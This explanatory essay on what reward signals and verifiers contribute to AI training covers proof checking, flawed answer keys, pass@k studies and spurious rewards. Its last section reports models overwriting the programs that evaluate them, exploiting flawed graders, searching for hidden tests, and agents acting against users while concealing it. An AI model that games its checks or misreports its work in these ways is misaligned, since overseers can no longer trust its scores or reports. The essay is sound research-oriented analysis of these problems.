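The weasel program can recognise its line only by comparing it with a stored copy, but many tests can recognise an answer without storing one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The procedure for checking a proposed list contains no names, and a computer has to look up only 44,850 pairs to carry it out. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is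 much faster than trying every possible one.

Proofs are similar. The program Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released a proof checked in Lean.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where each clause involves three variables. There are 2^n choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves a formula with m clauses in time

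(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The second exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no such c exists.

Nobody could have hidden this proof in the checker, since complexity theorists had spent 27 years working out what would follow if no such algorithm existed. The people who wrote Lean supplied rules for recognising a valid proof, and the person who stated the problem supplied a few lines of definitions, but neither the rules nor the definitions describe the algorithm.

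A defender of the objection could answer that the proof was already implicit in Lean's rules. In one sense it was, since a computer that checked every possible string of symbols in order would eventually find it. But if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules, then whoever wrote the rules put in every theorem, including those nobody will ever think of. The claim that a system can produce only what was put in would then be true, but it would place no useful limit on what the system might produce.

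How much a checker helps with the search is a deep question. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) explains that if P equals NP, which remains an open problem, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. In practice, being able to check proofs doesn't guarantee finding one. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). *OpenProblemBench* (2026) can't have an answer key, since its 82 problems in mathematics and physics are unsolved. They were chosen partly because a proposed solution would be comparatively easy to check.

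The first inference still applies to a proof checker. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses what they meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of possible faults, including formal statements that were trivially true. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement in this case and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

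He also calculated that the paper's best algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold an input that large, so the refutation doesn't help anyone solve real 3-SAT problems faster. But the hypothesis was about what happens as n grows without limit, so the refutation still answers the theorists' question.

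### An answer key with mistakes in it

A model can also be right when the answer key is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Graders compared the models' final answers with numbers the specialists had worked out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

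The model at first seemed to have done worse, because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. But when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answers matched. The model had produced correct results that nobody had put into the test and that would have been marked wrong under the original solutions.

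This was a test, and no model was trained on the marks. If a developer had used the uncorrected key to train a model, the model would have lost reward for each of those correct answers, just as the program with MEASEL in memory rejects WEASEL. Answer keys with errors are common. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of marked steps from maths solutions.

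The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed has more in common with the weasel line. The model had to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that the person who set the problem had information the model lacked, and that the solution relied partly on a play on the wording. None of the five models they tested solved it.

### One bit per answer

If the verifier doesn't contain the answer, the information has to come from somewhere else. Ewert and colleagues measured weasel searches in bits per query. They didn't apply this measure to language models, but it can also be applied to RLVR. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and much less if the model nearly always fails. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The table shows both effects for groups of eight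 answers.

| Chance that an answer passes | Bits per answer | Groups of eight with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

Random typing makes no progress with a yes-or-no score, but a language model can learn from one because it starts with a fair chance of success. That chance comes from pretraining, which produces the base model by training it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), pretraining provides much of the help that partial credit provides in the weasel program.

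The total feedback is small by the standards of the field. In one typical setup, each training step uses eight answers to each of 128 questions, so the rewards supply at most 1,024 bits. A thousand steps would supply about 128 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. Still, 128 kilobytes could specify more than 7,000 phrases of the weasel's length, so this limit doesn't prove that RLVR can't teach anything new. The questions and the model's own work on them also carry information.

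### Was the answer already in the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on maths problems, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with pictures. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

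The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

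Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the harder problem, which the base model usually solved at least once in 256 attempts.

With many attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it seldom got right. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. They also found that the trained models solved almost no competition problems that the base model couldn't.

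If these results hold generally, the trained model's answers came from pretraining rather than from the score used in RLVR. This is nearly the opposite of the weasel program, which starts with a random string and gets all its information about the phrase from the score. Yue and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but they do compare RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. They find that distillation widens the range of problems the model can solve. This may be partly because a worked solution of a thousand words gives the model far more information than a single mark.

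Other researchers have found that RLVR can extend a model's range:

- ProRL, a method that uses much longer training, led to lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but gains levelled off on others, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it.

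The first of the two results on overtraining could partly reflect luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts, even if it has learned nothing. The result for the hardest problems is better evidence, because it compares the two models' overall scores.

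On the other side, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test that gave each model 64 attempts at 30 problems. The base model solved 20, and the trained model solved 19 of those same 20 and no others. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result, but notes that 30 problems is a small sample and that it hadn't tried ProRL's recipe. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a way to protect rare correct answers during training, and finds that most of its benefit comes from problems that the base model could solve but that ordinary training would have lost. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to primacy bias, a tendency to learn too much from early experience.

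The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as all the problems it would ever solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, a monkey at a typewriter can already write the weasel line, and Dawkins's program adds only efficiency. Yet that gain in efficiency is the point of the program. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by using realistic numbers of attempts, and acknowledge that random text would eventually contain every solution. How many attempts to allow is still a choice, and a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts is of little use until training makes it reliable.

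An answer that the base model can produce may still be new, because a model can combine what it has learned into something that appears nowhere in its training text. The experiments compare a model before and after RLVR, so they can't show whether its rare successes before RLVR were copied or original.

### Rewards that carry no information

Making the score meaningless is a direct way to find out how much it contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model. The table gives the improvement on MATH-500 with different rewards, some of them from the first version of the paper.

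| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. In the weasel program, random scores would leave the string changing at random, with about one letter right. In the AI training, the improvement has to come from the model, the questions or the training method, because a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct.

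Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word or symbol. A 20% limit restrains a probability of 10% from rising above 12%, but it can't restrain a probability of 90%, because the ceiling would be 108% and no probability can exceed 100%. Random updates then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, and its answers tended to be better when it did. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same training.

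Gupta and Joshi review other researchers' alternative explanations. The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards prompt the model to retrieve memorised answers. If so, these models did have a stored target, but it was in the model rather than the scoring rule. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family.

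Some of the gain may reflect a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. An unsuitable prompt can lower a model's starting score, so that training seems to teach it mathematics when it has only learned the expected format. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding these requires no training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that these Qwen models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

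*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to train an OLMo model on strings of random tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of maths problems. The outcome was very different depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards were random in both cases, so the difference came from the instruction and what the model already associated with it.

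Wrong answer keys are also less harmful than the weasel comparison would suggest. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, replacing every reference answer with one of the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average. A weasel program with every letter of its target wrong would end with no letters right. Because the language model has already learned so much, a bad score does less damage to it than to a program that starts from nothing, unless the model learns to exploit the score.

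### Meeting the score and missing the aim

Researchers knew before 2025 that training a model too long against a learned score can keep raising the score while the quality of the model's work falls. Developers adopted verifiable rewards partly because they expected these to be harder to game, but recent evidence shows that models still exploit them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a small model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code ended up cheating on 99.9% of tasks and solving 1.2% of them. In another, the verifier checked only whether a model had labelled examples correctly, not whether it had found the rule behind them. One model listed the labels one by one on up to 74% of the hard tasks. On tasks that involve using software tools, 13 leading models exploited flaws in the automatic graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

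Such behaviour also occurs outside experiments designed to provoke it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and tried to conceal something. These are collected cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden tests. Without a check for cheating, those runs would count as successes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score.

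In one set of tasks, closing loopholes in the scoring rules cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing the number of tasks that the models solved. But the scoring rule alone doesn't determine whether a model will cheat. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave models a test program that they could overwrite, and two of eight learned to do so. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples before the reinforcement learning began. Only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, yet two of the six models started to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all, although they had the same loophole.

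A weasel program always starts from a meaningless string, so anyone who reads the target phrase knows where it will end up. Someone who read every line of that test program could have found the loophole, but to predict which models would use it, they would also have needed to know what each model had learned earlier. The researchers stopped the inherited cheating by removing examples that had passed the tests without solving the task, and they left the test program unchanged.
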